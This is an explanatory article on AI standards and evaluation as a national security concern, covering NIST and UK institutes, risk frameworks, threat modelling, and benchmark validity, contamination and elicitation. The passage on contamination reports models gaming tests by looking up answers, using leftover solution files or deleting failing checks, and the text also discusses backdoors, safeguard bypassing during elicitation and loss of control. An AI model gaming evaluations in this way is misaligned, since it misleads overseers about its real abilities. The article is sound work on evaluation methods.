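# AI Standards and Testing as a National Security Concern: Measuring and Managing Limitations and Societal Risks

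## What are AI standards and tests, and why do they matter for national security?

An AI standard is an agreed document that sets out how people should describe, build, measure or manage AI systems. An AI evaluation, or test, is any structured attempt to find out what a system can do, how it behaves or what effects it has. Standards and tests depend on each other. Two laboratories can compare results only if they measure the same thing in the same way, and a rule requiring a system to be "accurate" or "secure" means little until someone can check whether it is. For a long time, mostly engineers and trade officials worked on this subject, but since about 2019 governments have also treated it as a matter of national security. The United States and Britain now run public institutes that test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, for dangers such as the ability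 to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### What a standard does

*U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), a plan that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies, takes its definition of a standard from international practice. A standard is a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that offers "rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results". In the United States the private sector writes most standards, and a company may ignore one until a regulator cites it in a rule or a buyer puts it in a contract. Federal agencies do both, so a voluntary standard can determine what the government buys.

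AI standards serve several purposes. Terminology standards define words. ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard from 2022, defines terms such as "training data" and "AI agent". Measurement-method standards describe how to run a test so that results from different places are comparable. NIST developed such methods for disaster-response robots and took them to the standards organisation ASTM International. Management-process standards cover the organisation behind the product. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, calls for a company to assign responsibility for its AI, assess the risks and keep records, though a company could comply and still sell a poor system. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, covers similar ground. Performance requirements set a level that the system has to reach. NIST's 2017 digital identity guidelines required biometric matching, which includes face recognition,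 to accept the wrong person in no more than one comparison in a thousand.

A test method measures performance without setting a required level. The robot tests measure how well a machine copes with difficult ground. Buyers use the results to choose between models, but they decide for themselves what level of performance is good enough.

In 2019, NIST found at least some published standards in eight of the nine areas of AI it surveyed, including terminology, metrics and risk management. The exception was trustworthiness, which covered accuracy, explainability, reliability and security, and where work had only begun. NIST was wary of hurrying, because a standard set before the science is ready can lock in a poor understanding, though one set too late may be unable to displace a dominant supplier's technology. The caution has proved justified, as standards for testing AI were still at an early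 stage in May 2026. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reports that a NIST task group was then working on a "zero draft", a preliminary text for standards bodies to take up, on how to test and evaluate AI.

### From the first check to the certificate

Several testing terms sound alike but mean different things. Suppose a company builds a robot that enters collapsed buildings and uses AI to map rooms and spot survivors.

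Its engineers begin with verification, which checks whether the robot does what its written specification demands, such as recognising a person at ten metres in dim light. They may then run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare it with other robots. Benchmarks can shape a whole field. NIST has run one for search technology, the Text Retrieval Conference, since 1992, and more than 250 groups have taken part. The next step is red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm. The red team might fill a corridor with smoke or jam the robot's radio link.

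Validation asks whether the robot serves its purpose. A fire crew takes it through a realistic drill and perhaps discovers that it finds people reliably but reports them too slowly to be of use. Such a robot has passed verification and failed validation, because the specification left out something that mattered. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of "validation data", by which they mean examples they hold back during development to tune a model. That is a different thing.)

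All of these are evaluations. Conformity assessment ties them to a standard. The maker or an outside laboratory checks the robot against the published document and declares that it complies. In accreditation, a separate body examines the laboratory's staff, equipment and procedures and vouches for its competence. The laboratory must be accredited before it does the assessment for its certificates to be credible.

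This sequence doesn't suit large language models well. The robot has a specification and a job, but nobody has written down everything a general-purpose model should be able to do, and its developers may learn of an ability only after training has produced it. Verification therefore has little to check against, and validation would have to be done separately for every use. As a result, much frontier testing involves searching for abilities that developers didn't specify.

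### Three links to national security

AI raises three separate security concerns, misuse, reliability and rivalry, which official documents often combine. For instance, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 as treating AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector". Distinguishing the concerns is useful because a test designed for one may reveal little about the others.

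Misuse means that someone else uses AI against the country, as when a criminal group breaks into a power company with a model's help or a person planning a poisoning asks a model how to make the poison. In November 2024 the US government set up a taskforce to test models for such dangers, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the fields it covers as radiological and nuclear security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The tests must show what a model can do when testers try hard to bring out its full ability, and whether its safeguards (refusals, filters, limits on access) would stop an attacker from using that ability. They must also measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at the task with the model than with the other means available.

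One example of this work is DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI built under an agreement with NIST. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on them. The models were typically right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. Scale's research lead was more surprised that when a model recognised a question as potentially dangerous, it still answered in most cases. This is useful evidence about safeguards but weaker evidence about uplift, because no novice took part and a correct answer does not show that someone could carry out a working procedure. Measuring uplift properly means comparing people who have the model with people who do not. NIST has issued draft guidance on how to do this, which is open for comment until February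 2027.

Reliability concerns the AI that a state's own forces and agencies use. The fullest early statement of this worry came in 2021 from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which the US Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence. NSCAI's *Chapter 7*, on "justified confidence", describes systems that are brittle at the limits of their competence, which are hard to find in advance. An image classifier that works on clear desert photographs may fail on images of a snowy forest without any sign that they are unfamiliar. Opponents can also attack such systems, and operators tend to trust them either too much or too little.

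The commission took the phrase from an international engineering standard, which holds that the more people depend on a system, the stronger their grounds for confidence in it need to be. The commission feared accidents, but it also argued that if systems routinely failed to work as designed, commanders would not adopt them and Congress would not fund them. Poor testing could therefore deprive a country of AI's benefits as well as expose it to AI's faults.

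Military AI systems need test and evaluation in the military sense, meaning trials under the conditions of the mission, with the people who will operate the system, repeated as the software and surroundings change. A good score on a public benchmark does not replace these trials. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems*, a study for the US Department of the Air Force, points out that defence systems are more complex, more consequential and more heavily regulated than commercial ones. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) called for "an entirely new type" of testing because the methods that suited older equipment could not give commanders the assurance they needed.

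Rivalry concerns what another state gains when the world adopts its models or standards. The danger from models is fairly concrete. A ministry that builds its services on a rival's model might import answers that lean towards the rival government's views, or a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Testers can look for both, but a backdoor can be hard to find, and a clean result does not prove that there is none. They can also measure how capable the rival's models are and how widely people use them. NIST's testing centre has assessed several Chinese models in this way, including two that anyone can download, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 later that year.

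The gain from standards is more indirect. A country's firms may profit if an international standards body adopts rules that suit what they already make. NIST warned in 2019 that some governments manage standards centrally and use them to support domestic industry, "sometimes at the expense of a competitive, open marketplace". The evidence for whether that happens has to come from who writes the proposals, which of them the committees accept and who sells more afterwards, because no test of an AI model can settle it.

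The same result can mean different things under the three headings. If a model does very well on a set of hacking tasks, an official worried about misuse will see a warning. An officer who wants the model to defend a military network will learn that it can do the work, but not whether it will do so dependably on that network. An analyst of international competition will first want to know which country made the model.

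### Where the institutions came from

Early US work on AI standards aimed to make AI reliable and keep the country ahead of its rivals. In February 2019, President Trump ordered federal agencies to maintain the US lead in AI and called for technical standards that reflected federal priorities. NIST's plan, published that August, told agencies to participate consistently in standards work and fund research into measuring trustworthy AI. The National Security Commission on AI released its final report on 1 March 2021 after a unanimous vote, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The report called for a larger role for NIST, which would provide and regularly update standards, metrics and tools for judging AI models.

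Misuse became a central concern in 2023, when governments turned their attention to frontier models themselves. On 26 October the British prime minister announced an AI Safety Institute. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023), the minister responsible, explained to the House of Lords that the institute had grown out of an existing government taskforce on frontier AI. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described it as the first state-backed body of its kind, with a mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, in a speech in London on 1 November, the day Britain's AI summit opened at Bletchley Park. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit*, the US institute's first tasks included work on standards for safety, security and testing,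 and for authenticating AI-generated content.

Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech". The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change, and its chair said security had been the focus from the start. They may well be right about the research, but the announcement still excluded from the institute's focus some of the harms to society that people had associated with "AI safety".

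In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave a political reason: "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." Security testing continued, and the 2024 taskforce grew. Under its new mandate, the centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The mandate also emphasised international rivalry. CAISI was to assess foreign AI systems, resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and help ensure "US dominance of international AI standards". Authenticating AI-made content was no longer part of its mandate.

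The second American renaming, in autumn 2026, came instead from President Trump's dislike of the word "artificial", which he had complained about for more than a year. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the campaign from an offhand remark in July 2025 to a speech at the United Nations on 22 September 2026. An executive order issued a week after the speech, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), required the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". By late October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The duties listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page match the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place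 of "AI".

The new term can mislead because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect well beyond human ability. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order instead gives "Super Intelligence" the definition of artificial intelligence already in US law: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That definition covers a spam filter as well as a frontier model. Federal agencies still mix "Super Intelligence" and "artificial intelligence", sometimes on the same web page.

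## How can the risks and limits of an AI system be described?

Testing an AI system requires a precise question. Suppose a city wants a language model to summarise emergency calls for its dispatchers. "Is the model accurate?" is too vague to test. The testers first need to know the model's version, its instructions, and the tools and data it can reach, because a change to any of these can change the results. They need to know who will read the summaries, how quickly, and whether that person also hears the call. They also need a list of the errors that matter, because a wrong street name does far more harm than a misspelt surname. The city should decide before testing what error rate would stop it from buying the model, or it may be tempted to accept whatever rate the model achieves.

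Recent official guidance also starts with purpose. The US bank regulator OCC (2026) provides a framework for examiners who check how banks use AI. It begins with each system's purpose and permitted uses, then classifies the system's risks, and does not cover testing until the thirteenth of its sixteen components. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a NIST draft, the TEVV-Athlon Framework, that gives organisations a four-stage method for building tests around their own objectives.

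### NIST's framework and what it leaves open

The main American guide to describing AI risks is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023 for any organisation that builds or uses AI. NIST treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do, and divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

An organisation governs its AI systems by deciding who answers for them, what rules apply to them and how staff can raise concerns. It maps a system by describing its purpose, users, setting and known limits, and the people it could affect. The city might learn at this stage that many of its callers speak Spanish. The organisation then measures the risks it has found by choosing tests for them, starting with the most significant, and records any risk it cannot measure. The city could run the model on old recordings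 in both languages. Finally, the organisation manages the risks by deciding whether to go ahead and on what conditions. The city might allow the summaries only on screens that also play the call. If dispatchers later complain, it could return to the mapping stage.

NIST also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. Validity and reliability come first because a summariser that gets the calls wrong is useless, however well the supplier can explain how it works. The characteristics can conflict. For example, deleting addresses from the summaries would protect callers' privacy, but the dispatcher would no longer know where to send the ambulance.

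NIST lets users of the framework decide how much risk is acceptable, which tests to run and which characteristics to prioritize when they conflict, so the framework has no pass mark. Two cities could both follow it even if one accepts one wrong address in a hundred and the other accepts only one in ten thousand. This flexibility lets a hospital and a bank use the same document, but, as with ISO/IEC 42001, a supplier can follow the framework and still sell a poor product.

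On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment. The draft is retitled "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", in line with the government's new term for AI, and keeps the names of the four functions. The revision follows a disputed White House instruction of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

### Sorting the risks

Mapping is easier with a list of the kinds of risk to look for. The most widely backed list is in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that drew on advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers scams and other crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability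 and loss of control, in which a system acts in ways nobody can direct or stop. Systemic risks come from AI's spread through society, and the report concentrates on those affecting jobs and human autonomy.

This list only partly matches the security concerns of misuse, reliability and rivalry. Misuse appears in both, but the international report has no separate category for rivalry between states. Systemic risks have no obvious place among the security concerns because they can arise without an enemy or a fault. For example, people could lose their jobs to AI or get out of the habit of thinking for themselves, even if every system worked as its makers intended.

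The international list is also incomplete. Bengio and colleagues focused the 2026 edition on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability, so they left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered. A city that relied only on the 2026 list might never ask whether the summariser could leak a caller's medical details.

Some incidents also fall between the categories. Suppose a prankster phones the emergency line and reads out a sentence that makes the model mark every later call as a false alarm. The prankster had a malicious purpose but used no AI, and the model malfunctioned only because someone made it do so. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) handles such cases by separating attacks on AI systems from harms that arise through misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The distinction affects the choice of test. Testers study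 misuse by taking the attacker's place and seeing what they can do with the model's help. They study attacks on the city's system by trying to break it from outside, and reliability by running a large number of ordinary calls through it.

Another way to sort risks is by the evidence for them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates groups of risks separately on evidence and on severity. It finds that catastrophic risks have severe potential consequences but little real-world experience behind them, so the evidence comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgement. For effects on society and how people think, it finds limited harm so far that builds up over time. These ratings suggest that testing can help most with catastrophic risks, because nobody can wait for accident statistics on them. Even an excellent test before release would miss most of the slow social effects,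 so these need monitoring after release.

### From a category to a threat model

"Cyberattack" is still too broad a category to test, because it covers both a teenager defacing a school website and an intelligence service sabotaging a dam. A threat model narrows it by specifying an actor, the actor's goal, the steps to that goal, the step most likely to stop the actor (the bottleneck) and the harm that would follow. The description of the actor should include skill and knowledge, because help that greatly improves a novice's chances may be of no use to an expert. In a November draft on attacks against AI systems, NIST (2026) classifies attackers in a similar way, by their goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge.

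Take a small criminal group that wants to cut off a town's electricity and demand a ransom. It has to get into the power company's office network, move from there to the system that controls the supply, and cause an outage before engineers intervene. All the numbers in this example are invented. Groups of this kind make ten attempts a year, and the chances of success at the three steps are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The expected number of successful attacks is

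10 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.2 a year,

or about one every five years. The second step is the bottleneck. If an AI model raises the chance of passing it from 0.1 to 0.3, the figure becomes

10 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.6 a year,

or three every five years. The same gain of 0.2 would matter much less at either of the other steps.

| Step at which AI helps | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Expected successes a year |
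|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the office network | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Reach the control system | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Cause the outage in time | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.30 |

The table shows why testers look for the bottleneck. A model that is very good at writing the deceptive emails that get criminals into an office network would add less than half an attack every five years, while a model with more modest skill at navigating control systems would add two.

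The calculation leaves out a great deal. It assumes ten attempts a year, though a tool that makes attacks cheaper would probably attract more attackers. Twenty attempts with AI would give 1.2 successes a year. It also allows only one try at each step, but real attackers try again. Five independent tries at a step with a 0.1 chance of success give a 0.41 chance of getting through. The calculation ignores defenders, who can use AI too. If they cut the chance of success at the last step from 0.4 to about 0.13, they would cancel the whole increase. Finally, it counts every success equally, whether people lose light for an hour or heating for a week in January.

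The chances are also hard to estimate. Each should be the chance that a group passes a step given that it has passed the earlier ones. Groups that get into the office network are probably more skilled than average, so testers who test each step on new volunteers may underestimate the later chances. Experts may also disagree. If their estimates of the middle chance without AI range from 0.02 to 0.2, the starting figure ranges from 0.04 to 0.4 attacks a year, before any statistical error in the tests.

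With inputs this rough, I would not trust the answer as a forecast, but it is a good guide to what to test.

The testers should measure uplift at the second step, using a mock control system and people about as skilled as the criminals. The list of steps also shows who could intervene. The developer can make the model refuse, a cloud provider can close an account, and the power company can separate its networks. NIST's second draft of its guidelines on misuse, published in early 2025, was still mainly for developers but added material for other organisations in the supply chain.

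The same method works for accidents, with ordinary events in place of an attacker. For example, a caller on a bad line gives an address, the model writes down the wrong street, the dispatcher does not check it, and the ambulance goes to the wrong place. To estimate the probability of the second step, the city has to know how the model fails and how often.

### Confident errors

A language model can state a false answer as fluently as a true one. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a way to measure this tendency, which they developed at Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. They put 6,000 difficult factual questions to each model, on subjects such as law, health and software. The model has no search engine or other tools, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident. A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct,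 incorrect or not attempted. The "hallucination rate" is then

incorrect ÷ (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted).

In other words, it is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from three weeks earlier, gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Only one model answered more of the questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra, so a lack of knowledge does not explain Astra's high rate.

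The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly, not among all the answers it gives. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and answers 60% of the rest wrongly, so 30 of its 80 answers are false. Another model answers only 40 correctly but answers just 10% of the rest wrongly, so 6 of its 46 answers are false. The first model gives more correct answers, but people who rely on its answers will be misled far more often. A low rate is not enough to show that a model is useful, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

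These figures give the city a reason to look closely at guessing, but they do not predict the summariser's error rate, because the benchmark tests what a model remembers and the summariser works from a call. A more direct test would use calls in which nobody mentions a house number and count how often the model supplies one.

### Inconsistency and weak perception

Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single try, which can hide inconsistent answers to the same question. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this inconsistency with tasks that people find easy. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

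The Google researchers started with 321 tasks that at least one of five leading models had failed at least once in four tries. They wrote variants of each task that changed names, order or layout but required the same skill. They also gave each original task to four people with pen and paper, and dropped it unless at least three solved it. After a further check for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, they had 136 families of four questions, or 544 in all.

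Eighteen models answered every question six times, and their answers were used for two main scores. One is the usual chance of a correct answer on a single try. The other is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. Occasional errors lower this stricter score sharply. If a model gets a question right in five runs out of six, the chance that four runs drawn from those six are all correct is only one in three.

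| Model | One try | Sixteen out of sixteen | Sixteen out of sixteen, maths and algorithms | Sixteen out of sixteen, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

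The scores of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differ by less than seven points on one try, but by almost thirty when the models have to be right every time. The models rarely lack the ability, since the top twelve solved practically every question family at least once. On average, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Refusals of these harmless questions also explain a little of the shortfall. Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% if its refusals had not counted against it.

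The human volunteers answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly, which is below the best models' scores on a single try, and nobody asked them for sixteen correct answers in a row. These results therefore do not show that people are more dependable. Kelly and colleagues also chose the questions because models had failed them, so the failure rates are a poor guide to performance on everyday requests. The test does establish that a high average can coexist with recurring errors, which matters more for a system that handles thousands of calls a day than how it compares with a volunteer.

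An AI judge attributed 73% of wrong answers to problems of visual perception, chiefly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. A second judge agreed on the cause in 84% of cases. Giving a model more time to reason helps much less with pictures than with symbols. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low reduced its strict score by 42 points in maths and algorithms but by only 3 in vision. A buyer who pays for a higher reasoning setting can therefore still get a model that miscounts the people in a photograph.

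Human intuition is a poor guide to where such failures lie. Across 19 types of task, those that were easiest for people tended to be hardest for models. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects, which was among the models' weakest tasks. Different companies' models also tend to fail on the same problems. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. A second model from another supplier may therefore be a weaker safeguard than it seems, because it can have the same weaknesses as the model it is supposed to check.

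### Failure outside the tested conditions

A test result applies to the conditions of the test, and a small change can put a system outside them. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues studied, the model missed the detail that made the question different, and either solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. Armed forces have a harder problem because an opponent may change the conditions on purpose.

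A useful description of a system therefore states which conditions the evidence does not cover. NIST's 2023 framework lists how far the results extend beyond the conditions in which the developers built the system among the things to document. For the call summariser, the record might state that the testers used recordings in English and Spanish from ordinary weeks, with one caller on the line at a time. It should add that they had no recordings from a flood, when lines are poor, several people shout at once and callers may not know what street they are on. The city would then know that its accuracy figure does not apply during a flood, when it most needs the summaries.

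## What makes a test score a sound measurement?

In the hypothetical attack on a power company, the step most worth testing was the criminals' move from the office network to the system that controls the power supply. An official might call the ability to make that move "cyber capability" and ask for a number. To produce one, testers have to define the ability, choose tasks, set the model's prompts and tools, run the model several times, score the answers, estimate the error and report the result. A mistake at any stage can leave the official with a precise-looking number that is a poor measure of the ability.

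Official guidance on these stages is recent and unfinished. NIST's testing centre, then called CAISI, released a draft guide, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as preliminary, and they are voluntary. They cover benchmarks that a computer can run and grade, from choosing the benchmark to writing the final report. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which builds on the draft, came out in July and still links to the original text. The network's ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. The final version of AI 800-2 may carry a different number, since NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven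 Uplift* (2026) announces the November draft on uplift as SP 2400-801.

### Defining the ability and choosing the tasks

Cyber capability is what social scientists call a construct. Testers can't measure it directly, as they could a person's height, so they infer it from how a model does on particular tasks. Construct validity is the degree to which those tasks measure the ability testers say they do. A quiz on networking terms would have low construct validity as a test for the power company, because a model that can define "firewall" may still be unable to get past one.

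A usable definition is much narrower than "cyber capability". The testers might choose the ability to start from an ordinary office account on a network of twenty machines and take control of the computer that operates the circuit breakers, within eight hours and without human help. This definition clearly excludes skills such as writing the deceptive email that gained access to the account or hiding from a security team. The International Network advises testers to state such exclusions and to measure the parts of a complex ability separately. For example, if the control system's manual is in German, a model that reads German badly would fail for a reason that has little to do with hacking.

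Testers can check construct validity by comparing tests with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the two classic criteria. Convergent validity means that scores on different tests of the same ability rise and fall together from model to model. Discriminant validity means that those scores follow scores on tests of other abilities less closely. If models' scores on the power-company tasks correlated as strongly with their scores in French translation as with their scores on other hacking tasks, testers would have reason to suspect that the tasks measured general ability. Discriminant validity is difficult to show for language models because a stronger model tends to do better at almost everything.

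Published benchmarks often fall short of these ideals. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed language model benchmarks from six leading research conferences up to 2024. The researchers began with 46,114 papers, kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts had the right keywords, and used a language model to remove the irrelevant ones. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining papers and coded 445 benchmarks on how each defined, sampled and scored what it was meant to measure.

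| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they measured | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compared results with human performance | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Almost half the definitions were of terms whose meaning experts dispute, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, and 27% used at least some questions simply because they were easy to get. Questions chosen for convenience can distort a score in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic simple. A model's score on that exam is weak evidence of how well it handles awkward numbers.

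The review leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, and it could not cover tests that government institutes keep private. The experts also disagreed fairly often. When Bean and colleagues had 46 of the papers reviewed twice, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The percentages are therefore rough, but no plausible amount of disagreement would turn 16% into a majority.

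### Leaked and worn-out questions

A benchmark's questions may appear in a model's training data. Researchers call this contamination, or test leakage, and it inflates scores. Suppose a model can solve half of new problems of a certain kind, but a fifth of the test questions were in its training data and it has memorised the answers. It will score 60%, with 20 points from the leaked questions and 40 from solving half of the rest.

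One sign that test questions have leaked into a model's training data is that the model does much worse on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Models scored significantly lower on new problems similar to those in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. Questions can leak without any cheating by the developer, because people discuss popular benchmarks online and developers collect training text from the web. Even if the questions stay out of the training data, years of adjusting methods to one benchmark can produce models that are better suited to it than to the work it is meant to represent.

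Benchmark designers can add a "canary string" to their files. This distinctive run of characters helps developers filter the questions out of training data and helps testers detect whether the data included them. Designers can also generate new questions for each test or keep some questions private.

NIST chose to keep its test data private when it launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026. In the programme's road map, NIST (2026) invites data providers to supply private datasets, each with a worthwhile task, and model providers to submit models. NIST then runs each model on the data in a closed environment, so that developers cannot train on the questions, and scores every model the same way. Keeping the data private also lets NIST use datasets that their owners would never publish. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect both data and models as "controlled unclassified information",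 the US government's category for sensitive but unclassified material.

The programme started with results from a single model on three tests. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page describes them as image-analysis tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and gives August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period. NIST eventually wants to run hundreds of tests but has set no dates for this expansion, which depends on capacity and on how many people take part. It will publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty. For now, NIST warns that results on these tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones.

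Hiding the test data keeps developers from training on the questions, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them for wrong answers or judging whether the tasks resemble their own work, so they have to trust NIST on both. The protection weakens if a developer submits many versions of a model and keeps whichever scores best, because this gradually fits the model to the questions even though they remain hidden.

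Models can also find the answers or bypass the checks while a test is running. The International Network gives examples such as looking up the benchmark online, finding a solution file left in the test environment, and deleting the checks that a program is failing. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI regarded internet access as a particularly consequential choice for this reason. Cutting off access stops models from looking up answers online, but it makes a test of hacking ability less realistic because real criminals have the internet. Testers who allow access have to read the records of what the model did to see whether it looked up the answers.

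Even if its tasks never leak, a benchmark becomes saturated once the best models all score close to 100%, and it can no longer distinguish between them. A new model might be far better than its predecessor at attacking control systems, but if the predecessor solved 97 tasks out of 100, the new model can score at most three points higher. Mistakes in the answer key may put some of those points out of reach for a model that answers correctly. A test on which every model scores zero is no more informative, so testers need tasks of varied difficulty and have to keep adding harder ones.

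### Bringing out what the model can do

A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Testers try to bring out a model's abilities through better prompts, suitable tools or further training, which is called elicitation. On the power-company task, a model that can only write text cannot inspect the network. If the testers let it run commands, read the results and try again, it may do far better with no change to the model itself.

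Several settings can affect the result. More reasoning effort generally raises both scores and costs. Safeguards lower scores when the model refuses a task it could have done, so testers should record whether safeguards were on. Testers would normally turn safeguards off, or try to get around them, to find out what the model can do, and leave them on to find out what an ordinary user could get from it. The same model can also perform differently depending on which company runs it, because some providers compress a model to save money or let it read less text at once. The International Network suggests a trial on a few questions to check that the results roughly match the developer's published results.

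Too much elicitation can also inflate a score. Suppose testers try twenty equally good prompts, and each prompt's score has an independent chance error of two points. If they report the best of the twenty scores, it will on average be almost four points too high, purely by chance.

Testers should choose the prompt using some questions and measure the model on others. The International Network recommends a three-way split: two to five questions for exploring how the model behaves, 70–80% of the total for tuning the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Testers should not look at the final questions until they have finished tuning. The percentages are a rule of thumb, since a very large benchmark does not need to use most of its questions for tuning.

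Testers comparing models have to decide whether to give every model the same prompt. A buyer who wants to know how models respond to one set of instructions should keep the prompt constant. An agency worried about misuse should find the best prompt for each model, because a criminal would do the same. Both have to score every model the same way.

### Repeating and scoring

The inconsistent answers in *Humanity's First Exam* are a general problem. A model can answer the same question differently even when testers set the randomness in its choice of words, called "temperature", to zero. This happens partly because providers process requests in batches, which affects the calculation. Testers therefore run each task several times.

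Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. It points out that two systems with the same accuracy may fail in different ways, one always on the same tasks and the other on different tasks each time. For example, two models might each break into a network in 70% of runs. If one always fails on the same 30% of networks, the owners of the other 70% know they have a problem, and the rest are safe from that model for now. If the other has a 70% chance on any network, an attacker who tries five times has a 99.8% chance of getting in at least once, but only a 17% chance of succeeding all five times.

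How testers combine the runs should therefore depend on the question. Success in at least one of k tries, which researchers call "pass@k", is a reasonable measure for an attacker who can keep trying. Success on every try is more relevant for a system that defends a network. When a paper reports pass@k without giving k, readers cannot tell whether a high score reflects a strong model or a large number of tries.

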